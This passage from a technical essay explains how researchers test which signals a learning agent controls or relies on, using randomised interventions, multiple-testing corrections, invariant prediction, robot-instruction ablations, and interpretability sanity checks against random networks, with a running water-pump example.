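| It bears on the right speed | pressure at the foot of the tower | flow meter in the outgoing pipe |
| It does not | sensor on the pump's motor | loose wire |

The cooling fan is hard to classify because the pump doesn't affect it and it is a useful guide to demand only under some conditions.

A signal the agent cannot control can matter because it determines which action is right, as a traffic light does. It can also change how the things the agent does control respond. Heavy demand for water, for example, lowers the pressure that a given pump speed produces. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) distinguishes this second kind of signal from irrelevant background.

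### Randomising the agent's actions

In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) propose Interventional Boundary Discovery (IBD), a test for whether an agent affects a signal. They designed it for simulated robots that observe a list of numbers, or channels, some of which are distractors.

The program first collects 80 baseline runs of 200 steps each, in which a simple rule varies the actions in smooth waves and adjusts them slightly to the robot's state. It then collects 80 more runs in which it draws every action at random from the full range. For each run, channel and delay h, it calculates one summary:

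Δ = average size of the change in the channel over h steps

The delays are 1, 5 and 10 steps, because an action may take a while to affect a channel. For each delay, each channel has 80 summaries from the baseline runs and 80 from the random ones. A Welch t-test, which compares the averages of two groups without assuming that they are equally spread out, gives a p-value for the difference. If the actions have no effect on the channel, both groups come from the same distribution and any difference between their averages is due to chance. The channels that pass the test form a "mask", and the robot learns its task from those channels alone.

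The random actions protect the test against hidden common causes. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which a hidden cause C influences both the action a and a distractor d, while the action influences a real channel s:

a = C + noise, d = C + noise, s = a + noise

C might be the weather, which affects both the operator's pump speeds and the fan, and s might be the pressure. Suppose C has a variance of 1, the noise in a and d has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise in s has a standard deviation of 2. The correlations are then

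corr(a, d) = 1 / 1.01 = 0.99

corr(a, s) = √(1.01 / 5.01) = 0.45

Anyone who picks the channel most closely associated with the action will choose the distractor. If the program instead draws the actions independently of C, with the same variance of 1.01, the correlation with the distractor falls to zero and the correlation with the real channel stays at 0.45.

Liu and colleagues added a hidden process to three robot tasks that disturbed the actions and drove 12 distractor channels. They scored each selection of channels with F1, which is 1 when the selection contains every real channel and nothing else. A method that picks the channels sharing the most information with the actions scored 0.92 with the hidden process off. With the process on, its score fell to 0.40, and it selected 8.5 of the 12 distractors on average. IBD scored about 0.95 with the process on.

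### Correcting for many tests

With 100 distractors and three delays, IBD runs 300 tests on useless channels, and about 15 of them should give a p-value of 5% or less. The program therefore corrects twice. For each channel it takes the smallest of the three p-values and multiplies it by three, which is the Bonferroni correction. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across channels. This sorts the p-values of all n channels from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

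p_k ≤ (k / n) × 0.05

where k is its position in the list. That channel and all those before it pass.

Suppose four of ten channels have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.041, and the other six have p-values above 0.2. The first four limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so three channels pass. Without correction, the fourth would also have passed. A Bonferroni correction would have applied the 0.005 limit to all ten channels and accepted only the first.

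Benjamini–Hochberg is designed to keep the expected share of false channels among the accepted ones at or below 5%. If all the pump's terminals were independent loose wires, the chance that any of 100 passed would be at most 5%, compared with 99.4% without the correction. But the guarantee requires the tests to be independent or related in a particular way, and some of the distractors imitated real channels. In the experiments with the hidden process, 8.7% of the accepted channels were false. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 5 for 100 channels, and is valid however the tests are related. It accepted no false channels and found 95.4% of the real ones, compared with 97.5% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

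### Returns in twelve settings

Liu and colleagues then trained agents on six simulated tasks with 6, 50 or 100 added distractors. Some distractors varied on their own, some imitated real channels, and some drifted as the task progressed. The table gives the average return over five training runs. The last column shows the best of three methods that select channels from recorded data without a randomised comparison, all of which were given the correct number of channels to choose.

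| Task (real channels) | Distractors | All channels | IBD mask | Real channels only | Best passive selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (24) | 6 | 857 | 854 | 785 | 884 |
| Walker | 50 | 902 | 792 | 785 | 220 |
| Walker | 100 | 414 | 842 | 785 | 87 |
| Cheetah (17) | 6 | 508 | 429 | 472 | 270 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 113 | 479 | 472 | 70 |
| Cheetah | 100 | 63 | 436 | 472 | 62 |
| Reacher (6) | 6 | 748 | 939 | 925 | 476 |
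| Reacher | 50 | 12 | 929 | 925 | 12 |
| Reacher | 100 | 8 | 907 | 925 | 13 |
| Cart-pole (5) | 50 | 725 | 834 | 821 | 161 |
| Finger (9) | 50 | 365 | 587 | 775 | 4 |
| Hopper (15) | 50 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The paper reports that IBD matched training on the real channels in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception is presumably the finger task, where results varied widely between runs. The mask helped most when distractors greatly outnumbered real channels. With few distractors, agents that received every channel did about as well as masked agents or slightly better. On the hopper task, even agents trained on only the real channels earned almost no return, so distractors were not the main obstacle.

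On the reacher task with 50 distractors, another method, which infers past actions from later observations, selected four of the six real channels and two distractors, and the return was 28. Liu and colleagues attribute the low return to the distractors, but the distractors had replaced two real channels, and losing those probably mattered more. With 100 distractors, IBD selected all six real channels and about one distractor, and the return was still 907.

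Δ measures movement, so the test misses a channel whose average level shifts but which fluctuates as much as before. The researchers added six such channels to each of three tasks, and the standard version of the test found almost none. When they also tested each run's average level, they found all six every time, with little harm to the results elsewhere.

### Useful signals that the mask removes

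On the pump, IBD's mask would keep the motor sensor, which misled the imitator, and discard the flow meter, the best available guide to demand. In a self-driving car, it would discard the traffic-light signal. This problem cannot show up in the twelve settings, because every useful channel in them responds to the agent's actions.

Other methods that keep only what an agent controls have the same problem. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, trained networks to summarise the screen of a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. One network learned to keep whatever helped it infer the agent's action between two screens. The fruit's position, unlike the paddle's, doesn't help with this, so the summary recorded the fruit poorly. Agents trained on the summary learned more slowly and ended with lower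 returns.

A method that keeps whatever is predictable can fail too. In Pendharkar's main experiment, a patch in the corner of the picture is set at random at every step, and the agent earns a reward if its action matches the patch. Networks trained to predict their own later summaries of the picture dropped the patch, and a simple classifier could read it from their summaries only 51% of the time, no better than guessing. A version designed to keep what the agent controls did no better. Training the network to predict the reward as well raised the classifier's accuracy to 100%, or to 77% when only one step in fifty had a reward label. These small artificial tasks show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is.

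*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) keeps the uncontrollable signals in the task description instead of deleting them, but models them separately because they evolve the same way whatever the agent does. IBD's result is also useful for labeling signals, since a signal that the agent doesn't affect cannot become a record of the agent's own mistakes, as the brake light did.

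### Replacing, shuffling, delaying and removing a signal

Changing only one signal can show whether a policy relies on it. Yang and colleagues, for example, asked each mathematics question with and without a cue. Determining whether the policy should rely on the signal takes more care.

Suppose the pump runs fast when the voltage is high and slowly otherwise. If the terminal leads to the cooling fan, this rule picks the right speed in 74% of hours, using the frequencies given earlier. The engineers can shuffle the voltage readings among all hours, or only among hours of similar temperature.

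| Source of the voltage | Intact | Shuffled among all hours | Shuffled within hot and within cool hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling fan | 74% | 59% | 74% |
| Perfect flow meter | 100% | 56% | 68% |

The full shuffle hurts performance in both cases, so it shows that the controller relies on the signal but doesn't distinguish the fan from the meter. The restricted shuffle does distinguish them, because the fan carries no information about demand once the temperature is known. But this test works only if somebody suspected that temperature mattered and recorded it.

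Full shuffles also create combinations that never occur. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the example of a shuffled dataset that contains retired children. A model has to extrapolate to such cases, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that this can make an irrelevant feature look important if it is correlated with a relevant one. Restricted shuffles reduce this problem, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) warns that they change what the result means. In the table, the restricted shuffle shows no loss for the fan, although the controller relies on nothing else, because it measures what the signal adds beyond the temperature, not how much the controller uses it.

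Delaying the signal tests whether its timing matters. If the pump performs just as well with yesterday's voltage from the same hour, the controller is probably using the voltage only to track the town's daily routine, which it could get from the clock. If a ten-minute delay makes the controller miss surges in demand, either the voltage carries information about current conditions or the policy fails when the voltage disagrees with its other inputs.

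The most common test is removing the signal, but the results can be hard to interpret, as experiments with robots that follow written instructions show. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) blanked out the instructions given to the model OpenVLA-OFT. Its success on a group of simulated tasks with different objects hardly changed. This could mean that the model never used the instructions, or that it could manage without them because each scene suggested the task. The researchers then changed the instruction and the goal, for example from picking up alphabet soup to picking up tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually carried on with the original task. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports nearly unchanged movements even when the instruction was a string of random letters.

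A different test is to train a new model without the signal, which shows whether the task needs it. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with another robot model on the same benchmark.

| Group of tasks | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three groups, each scene goes with one task, so the instruction is almost redundant. In the last group, the same scene can go with different tasks. An engineer who tested only the first three groups might conclude that the robot doesn't need instructions.

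The long tasks show the opposite risk, that a finished policy can depend on a signal even if a policy retrained without it would do nearly as well. Blanking the instruction substantially reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success on these tasks, while the model trained without instructions lost only six points. The comparison is loose because the models differ.

Backup signals can also hide a dependence. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, the robots failed almost completely. When they blacked out only the camera that viewed the scene from outside, three models still used the camera on the robot's wrist and succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials.

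The result also depends on what replaces the signal. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that two newer models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, reacted little to rephrased instructions or to instructions that named absent objects, but strongly to empty ones and to words about direction. An empty instruction may disrupt a model's behavior simply because the input is unfamiliar. It is safer to try several replacements, including realistic ones that call for a different action.

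A heat map of influential pixels, like the one that pointed to Sonic's scoreboard, cannot replace these tests. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) checked explanations drawn from such maps by altering the state of Atari games. As the score rose in ordinary play, it stayed prominent on the map. When the researchers intervened, changes in reward correlated only weakly with changes in prominence (0.04 to 0.27).

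### Finding where a correlation breaks

A policy can rely on a false signal for a long time without harm, until it reaches one of the few situations where the signal is wrong. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes a way to search for those situations before deployment.

The program starts from critical states, where the agent's estimate of future reward is higher than in any state it could reach next. In these states, the agent is often about to complete part of the task. The program then changes one feature to create a combination of feature values that the agent has rarely or never encountered, and lets the agent continue for a few steps.

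If the agent fails after the state is changed, it may have relied on a correlation that the change broke, or the change may have made the task impossible, for example by moving the goal out of reach. To find out which, the program trains other policies on different subsets of the features, as de Haan and colleagues did, and starts them from the same altered state. If one of them does much better, the task was possible and the original agent failed because of the features it used.

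Gajcin and Dusparic tried this on agents with planted faults. One agent drove a taxi and had learned to infer each passenger's destination from a description of the passenger. The program flagged 4 of the agent's 16 critical states, all of them drop-offs. It did not flag the pick-ups, where the destination doesn't matter.

Another agent had learned to copy the car in front instead of watching the traffic light. The program flagged the case where the light is red but the car in front drives on. A policy that ignored that car's action stopped correctly, but it would not suit the whole journey, because the agent needs to know what the car is doing to avoid hitting it. Whether an agent should rely on a signal can therefore change from one moment to the next. After both agents were retrained with different features in the flagged situations, the program raised no flags for either.

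The researchers compared only four subsets of features for the taxi and three for the traffic task, and they inspected the flagged states by hand. With 30 features of ten values each, every critical state would have 300 altered versions to try.

### Rewards for informative experiments

The agent itself can look for situations that break a correlation. Volodin and colleagues built a game in which a player eats food to stay healthy and collects keys to open chests. On one map, the player almost always picks up the key before reaching the food. The display also sometimes shows food where there is none. A program that learns to predict the game from recorded play therefore predicts that holding a key helps to restore health. To correct this, the player has to use the key on a chest and then eat without one.

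Ordinary play rarely includes that sequence, so the researchers gave the agent a new reward for producing it. They tried three designs. If the learned model claims that feature A raises feature B, the first design pays

reward = A − B

so the agent looks for cases where A is high and B is low, which should not happen if the claim is true. The second rewards the agent for setting one feature to a chosen value while keeping everything else as usual. The third pays the agent whenever the model predicts badly. After each round, the program retrains the model on the old and new data together.

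On a map with randomly placed objects, random actions were enough to find the correct model. On the fixed map, random play and play for the game's own reward very rarely found it, and play for the new rewards found it more often. Rewarding bad predictions worked best. The other new rewards required picking the right link or feature to test, and they stopped leading to useful experiments as the game grew more complicated.

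Volodin and colleagues prove that random actions are sufficient, given enough data, if some model can predict the game perfectly. When every model makes some errors, rare but informative situations may have too little influence on the result. If reaching one takes 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, a random player will get there about once in a million attempts. The researchers therefore define the best model by its performance under the policy that exposes it most:

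best model = the model G with the smallest value of max_π L_π(G)

where L_π(G) is the model's average error on data collected by policy π.

Rewarding bad predictions is a form of curiosity, so a noisy television could presumably distract this agent too. Its experiments can also be destructive. A pump controller with the same reward might empty the tower because it had never seen that happen.

### Relationships that hold across environments

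Conditions also change without an experimenter, and old records from different conditions can serve as a partial substitute for an experiment. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use such records to look for the causes of a chosen variable Y. They assume that some set S of the measured variables satisfies

Y = μ + γ · X_S + noise

with the same μ, the same γ and the same distribution of noise in every environment. The program tests every possible set and rejects those whose relationship with Y differs between environments. It then reports only the variables that belong to every surviving set.

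The same logic works for the pump, with Y as the demand for water and heat and the fan's voltage as the candidate causes. One hour in five is hot in the first summer and one in ten in the second, when the cabinet stands in an air-conditioned building where the fan switches on at random.

| Set | Chance of heavy demand, first summer | Second summer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32% | 26% | rejected |
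| Voltage | 62% when high | 26% when high | rejected |
| Heat | 80% when hot, 20% when cool | same | survives |
| Both | 80% when hot, 20% when cool, whatever the voltage | same | survives |

Heat is the only variable in both surviving sets, so the program reports heat. If the second summer had been as hot as the first, demand would have been heavy in 32% of hours in both summers. The set containing neither variable would then also have survived, and the program would have reported nothing.

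Because of this caution, a false cause can appear in the report only if the program has rejected the true set. If each test wrongly rejects a true set at most 5% of the time, the report has at least a 95% chance of containing no false causes, no matter how many sets the program tries.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that can fail. If the town builds a school between the two summers, demand rises at every temperature and the program may reject the true set. A hidden cause that affects both demand and the candidates can also cause errors. Peters and colleagues extend the method to some hidden causes, but the tests then become much harder to compute. The basic version also excludes feedback loops that pass through Y. Controllers often create such loops, since the pump's speed depends on the pressure, which in turn depends on the pump's speed. The program also can't identify any causes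 from records of a single environment, however many records there are.

A controller can also use signals that don't cause what it is predicting. A flow meter's reading is an effect of demand, so the method correctly leaves it out of the report, but the pump should still use it. Suppose the meter is right 90% of the time. Demand is heavy in 81% of the hours with a high reading in the first summer but only 76% in the second, because heavy demand has become rarer while the meter's accuracy has stayed the same. At a given temperature, though, the same reading implies the same chance of heavy demand in both summers. The engineers may therefore find the list of surviving sets more useful than the final report.

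### Experiments that nobody runs

All these methods require that someone make a change or that one has already happened. IBD needs to override the agent's actions, and Liu and colleagues note that a physical machine would need a safe procedure for this. Random speeds could drain the town's tower. The engineers could choose at random between two acceptable speeds, but the effect of a smaller change is harder to detect. Detecting an effect a tenth as large with the same reliability takes about 100 times as many runs, or 8,000 instead of 80. The engineers would also learn nothing about a sensor that responds only at full speed.

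Redundant signals also increase the number of tests needed. If the pump can run on either of its two flow meters, removing one at a time can make it look as if neither matters, so the tests must also remove signals together. With 20 signals, there are 190 pairs to remove and over a million combinations in all.

Success in the tested conditions only loosely limits how often a signal could fail elsewhere. A signal that works in all of 20 randomly chosen environments could still fail in up to 14% of such environments, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes that the next environment comes from the same source as the first 20, which would not be true once the town moved the control cabinet.

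## Testing an explanation against chance

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues made a point about statistics by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They had bought the salmon, already dead, at a fish market, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*. The analysis still found places in its brain where activity seemed to follow the photographs.

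A typical scan consists of about 130,000 small blocks, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. As with the hundred loose wires, some voxels will pass by chance unless researchers correct for the number of tests. Bennett wanted to persuade the minority who still skipped this correction to make it.

People who explain trained networks can make the same mistake. They can also make one that no correction for many tests will catch.

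### A network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the dead salmon demonstration with BERT, a language model in which each layer turns every word of a text into a list of numbers, called activations. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some combinations of activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, at p-values below 5%. As in the salmon study, the researchers had run many tests without correcting for the number of tests, so some were likely to pass that threshold by chance.

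They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. It predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than guessing. This result is harder to dismiss because the activations probably do contain information about sentiment. A random network produces similar activations for a word each time it appears, so the average over a sentence retains traces of its words. A probe can therefore learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews, even though BERT has not learned to represent sentiment.

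The fair comparison is therefore with random networks instead of guessing. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as the probe's accuracy on new sentences, and calculate it for the trained network.
2. Build B networks of the same design with random weights.
3. Apply the whole method to each of them, including training a new probe, and calculate the same score.
4. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one, and calculate

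p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If it were another random network, it would be equally likely to have any rank among all B + 1 networks. With 20 random networks, the p-value is 1/21 (4.8%) if none matches the trained network and 2/21 (9.5%) if one does.

The researchers tried this on three kinds of published findings. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did statistically better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat guessing.

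The third finding was that a small Pythia language model encodes the locations of places. The researchers used a probe to predict latitude and longitude from the activations for each place name. For comparison, they kept the trained word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the first layer, and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings already contained information about location, and the trained layers added slightly to it. By the end of the network, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random versions. Even a small improvement can be this many standard deviations when the random networks all score much the same.

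BERT may still encode information about sentiment despite the sentiment result. The probes used the plain average of each sentence's activations, and the later layers showed a rising trend compared with the random networks. A different probe might have found a clear difference.

### Maps that survive the loss of the network

Earlier researchers had used similar controls for particular methods, including saliency maps, which are heat maps of influential pixels like the one that highlighted Sonic's scoreboard. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what an image classifier has learned. They replaced its weights with random ones, working back from the output to the input, and redrew the maps as they went. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared their maps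 with those of a normally trained network.

The simplest maps show the gradient, the estimated effect of a slight change to each pixel. These maps changed substantially in both tests, so they passed. Guided Backpropagation maps did not change, however many weights the researchers randomised. A map for a photograph of a bird still outlined the bird after randomisation had erased everything the network had learned about birds. Such maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. An engineer cannot use them to find a fault in a network if they would look the same whatever the network had learned.

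Another method multiplies the gradient by the picture itself:

map = pixel value × gradient at that pixel

The bird remained visible in these maps too, because the picture is one of the two factors multiplied to make them. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, lost their relation to those in the original map almost as soon as the randomisation began. A person looking at the maps could easily have missed this change.

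The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the check a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A program that coloured pixels arbitrarily, with the network's weights as its source of randomness, would pass it.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe also learns, so its accuracy may reflect its own ability rather than the network's. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. "Cat" might always count as a verb and "ran" as an adjective. Nothing about language helps with this task, so a probe has to memorise the tag for each word. They define

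selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have done nearly as well by memorising a word list. Its accuracy is therefore poor evidence of what ELMo represents, although the control doesn't show that it did memorise one.

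Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may simply make individual words easier to identify.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes Hewitt and Liang's assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. The activations also contribute because they identify the word, and a flexible enough learner can learn the random tags from that information alone. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other test indicated the opposite.

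The best control depends on which shortcut one suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's written reasoning would make patching succeed. Patching copies activity from one run of a model into another. It succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on success labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they detected more than position.

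### Describable features in random models

Sparse autoencoders usually separate a network's activity into too many features for people to examine, so a language model writes a description of each feature from passages in which it is active. To score a description, a language model receives passages with highlighted words and uses only the description to predict which highlights are correct.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to randomised versions of them. Descriptions of features from the trained and random versions scored about the same in the largest model, but those from the random versions scored lower in the smallest. When the researchers replaced every word's embedding with fresh noise each time it occurred,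 scores fell to about chance. The descriptions therefore seem to work on random models because each word keeps the same embedding.

The scores did not reflect one difference between the features. Features in the random models tended to respond to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more.

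In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In some versions they fixed the features' directions at random values or kept them close to those values, and in another they fixed what activates each feature. These versions scored 0.87 for the quality of descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 for making targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.72. The versions were only partly random, since their remaining parts were still trained, but an autoencoder can evidently earn most of its score on the standard tests without learning its features freely.

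### What beating a random network leaves open

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. Suppose the town's engineers train a probe to read the demand for water from the pump controller's internal activity, and it does better than on any random controller. They conclude that the controller has a flow meter. The probe would do just as well if the terminal were actually connected to the cooling fan. The comparison would not reveal that the engineers had mislabeled the signal, or that the signal will fail when the cabinet moves.

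It also doesn't show that the controller uses the information, just as finding patients' race encoded in a chest X-ray network did not show that the diagnoses relied on race.

The result also depends on the choice of random network. In the geography experiment, randomising the word embeddings as well would have made knowledge already in the embeddings appear to come from the later layers. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers or use a partly trained copy, and each comparison tests something different.

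An explanation needs to beat a random network only if it makes a claim about what training produced. The claim "these activations show which words are in the sentence" can also be true of a random network, so failing to beat one would not refute it.

### Testing stories about game players

Controllers allow a more demanding test, because an explanation of an agent's behaviour should predict how the agent responds when someone changes its surroundings. Researchers have rarely run such tests. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims were explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

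They rewrote such explanations in a fixed form: certain objects are prominent on the saliency map because the agent has learned to represent something, and this leads it to behave in a certain way. They then tested three of these explanations by changing the state of the game itself. Changing the game state avoids a weakness of saliency maps, which are often made by blurring or greying out pixels and so showing the agent images that the game could never produce.

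The first story is that agents playing the brick-breaking game Breakout learn to aim at tunnels. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, and the map lights up around the tunnel. If the story is right, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves sideways. But the bright area faded when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern. Because the brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was, it is poor evidence that the agent recognises tunnels in general. The agent may still aim at some tunnels, since the test measured the map and not the agent's aim.

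The second explanation concerns Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as prominent on the map as the player's figure, perhaps because the agent used it to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers froze the score, reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, so it did depend on the display. This fits the explanation, but an agent might also play badly because a score of 3,000 at the start of a game is unfamiliar. The map did not help decide between the two, because the score's prominence on it was only weakly related to the loss of reward.

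The third explanation was that the agent playing Amidar had learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies, since enemies seemed to become more prominent in the maps as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the pattern was inconsistent. One of the five enemies was more prominent when it was close (a correlation of −0.28 with distance), while another was slightly less prominent when close (0.12). When the researchers moved the enemies, all five correlations lay between −0.07 and 0.04. People had apparently seen a pattern because they expected one. The agent may still avoid nearby enemies, but the maps are not evidence that it does.

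*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) later applied the random-weights check to saliency maps for game-playing agents. The check can detect a map that ignores the agent, but a map that passes can still lead to false explanations like these.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even a true prediction may not single out one explanation. An explanation is non-identifiable if the available evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because they all continue to fit. An image classifier's sufficient input subsets raised a similar difficulty, because one image can contain several.

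*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example that can be adapted to the pump. Suppose two components inside the controller, A and B, each copy a signal that is 1 when demand is heavy and 0 when it is light. The pump runs fast if either component is 1. An engineer looks for the circuit, meaning the set of components that produces this behaviour, and tests each candidate by switching off everything else.

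| Proposed circuit | Pump's behaviour with everything else off | Predicted speed in light demand if A is set to 1 | Predicted speed in light demand if B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | correct | fast | slow |
| B alone | correct | slow | fast |
| A and B | correct | fast | fast |

All three circuits pass the engineer's test. Setting each component to 1 in turn while demand is light identifies the correct one, because the real pump runs fast both times and only the third circuit predicts that. Choosing the simplest circuit would not identify it, since A alone and B alone are equally simple and each leaves out half the mechanism.

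We know which interventions to try in this example, but in a large network, backup pathways may operate only in some situations, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that passed a causal test of whether the network carried them out.

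Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result about that kind of causal test, which needs a map from the network's activity to the variables of the proposed algorithm. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm. Most researchers prevent this by allowing only linear maps, but then the test's result depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly.

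On a larger scale, sparse autoencoders can also account for most of the variation in activity while missing most of the features that produced it. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The true features of real activity are unknown, so all four designs would have looked equally successful there.

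### Judging an explanation by its use

One reply is that an explanation need not be the only true one, as long as it lets people predict and control the system. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely takes this view. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that stands in for the network and answers a chosen set of questions about it, including what would happen under an intervention. The explanation's quality is then its average error:

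L(e) = average over the questions of D(network's true answer, answer given by explanation e)

where D measures the difference between two answers. People are free to choose the questions, but once they have done so, which explanation has the lowest error is a matter of fact. For someone who wants only to predict the pump's speed in ordinary operation, "A alone" has no error at all and is as good as the full account.

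An explanation still needs to be compared with chance, because it can look useful when the questions were easy or when somebody tried many explanations and kept the best. People who believe that a network carries out one true algorithm similarly need evidence that rules out other algorithms.

It is also hard to list in advance every question that will matter. Suppose one engineer believes that the circuit is A alone and removes B as unnecessary. The pump runs as before, which seems to confirm the explanation. A second engineer, whose predictions from "B alone" have been equally successful, then removes A, and the pump no longer speeds up when demand is heavy.
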